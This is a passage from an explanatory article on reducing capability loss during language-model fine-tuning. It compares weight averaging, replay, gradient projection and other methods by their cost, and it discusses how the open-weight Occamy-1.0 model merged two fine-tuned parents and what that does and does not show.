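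Shenfeld and colleagues did not test averaged models, but if KL divergence largely determines forgetting, as their finding suggests, averaging helps only when it gives more reward at the same KL divergence. Ramé and colleagues found this advantage when they compared averaged models with checkpoints from their own runs. Measuring KL divergence, reward and retained ability for the same set of merged models would show whether averaging also reduces forgetting in some other way.

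### What each method costs

Averaging uses the least computation of these methods and is the only one that lets developers change the trade-off after training. The times in the table come from Sun and colleagues, whose ordinary supervised run took 1 hour 49 minutes.

| Method | Extra training | Extra memory | Data needed | Adjustable after training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging once at the end | None | Both models during the merge | Validation questions to choose λ | Yes |
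| Replay | 2.2 times the ordinary run's time | Little | Old training data or a substitute | No |
| OGPSA | 1.6 times the ordinary run's time | One model-sized direction per protected ability | About 200 examples per ability | No |
| Null-space projection | One decomposition per layer, then a projection at each update | One square matrix per layer | General text | No |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | Generating answers throughout training | Depends on the method and reward | Prompts and a reward | No |
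| BALIGN | One pass over the pairs, then a shorter run | Little | A sample of general-ability data | No |

OGPSA stores one number per weight for each protected direction, so two directions for an 8-billion-parameter model take 32 gigabytes of memory in a 16-bit format. Niu and colleagues reduce GPU memory use by keeping most of their matrices in ordinary memory and loading them onto the GPU one layer at a time.

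A developer could also combine these methods by training with projection on carefully chosen pairs, then averaging the result with the starting model if the tax is still too high. But if projection has already removed most of the harmful changes, averaging would mostly undo useful ones.

### Merging in a released model

Occamy-1.0 is an open-weight model for long office tasks involving files, tools and code. According to the Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026), the developers started from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. They trained one copy for long tasks and another for a wider range of shorter ones, then averaged the two with equal weights. A final round of reinforcement learning produced the released model. (The title's Pareto frontier concerns performance against the cost of running the model, not reward against lost ability.)

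The averaged model beat both parents on AutomationBench, which tests automated workflows, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. It scored slightly below the better parent on Claw-Eval, a test of office tasks. On WildClawBench, another test of long tasks, it scored 48.3, close to the midpoint of its parents' 50.8 and 45.3. The Accio Team describes merging as a way to balance capabilities rather than improve them all uniformly.

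The final stage of training, after the merge, raised the Claw-Eval score from 79.2 to 82.2 but lowered the AutomationBench score from 29.0 to 27.6. Merging before the last stage therefore doesn't protect the model from later losses.

Occamy is an average of two parent models trained from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so it provides only indirect evidence about recovering lost abilities by averaging a model with an earlier version of itself. Each parent's changes enter the merge at half strength, as they would in an average with the starting model at λ = 0.5, but the merge also includes the other parent's changes. A gain over one parent could come from undoing some of its training or from adding skills that the other learned. To separate the two, the developers could average each parent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and run the same benchmarks. If those averages also improved on AutomationBench, partial undoing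 would explain at least some of the gain.
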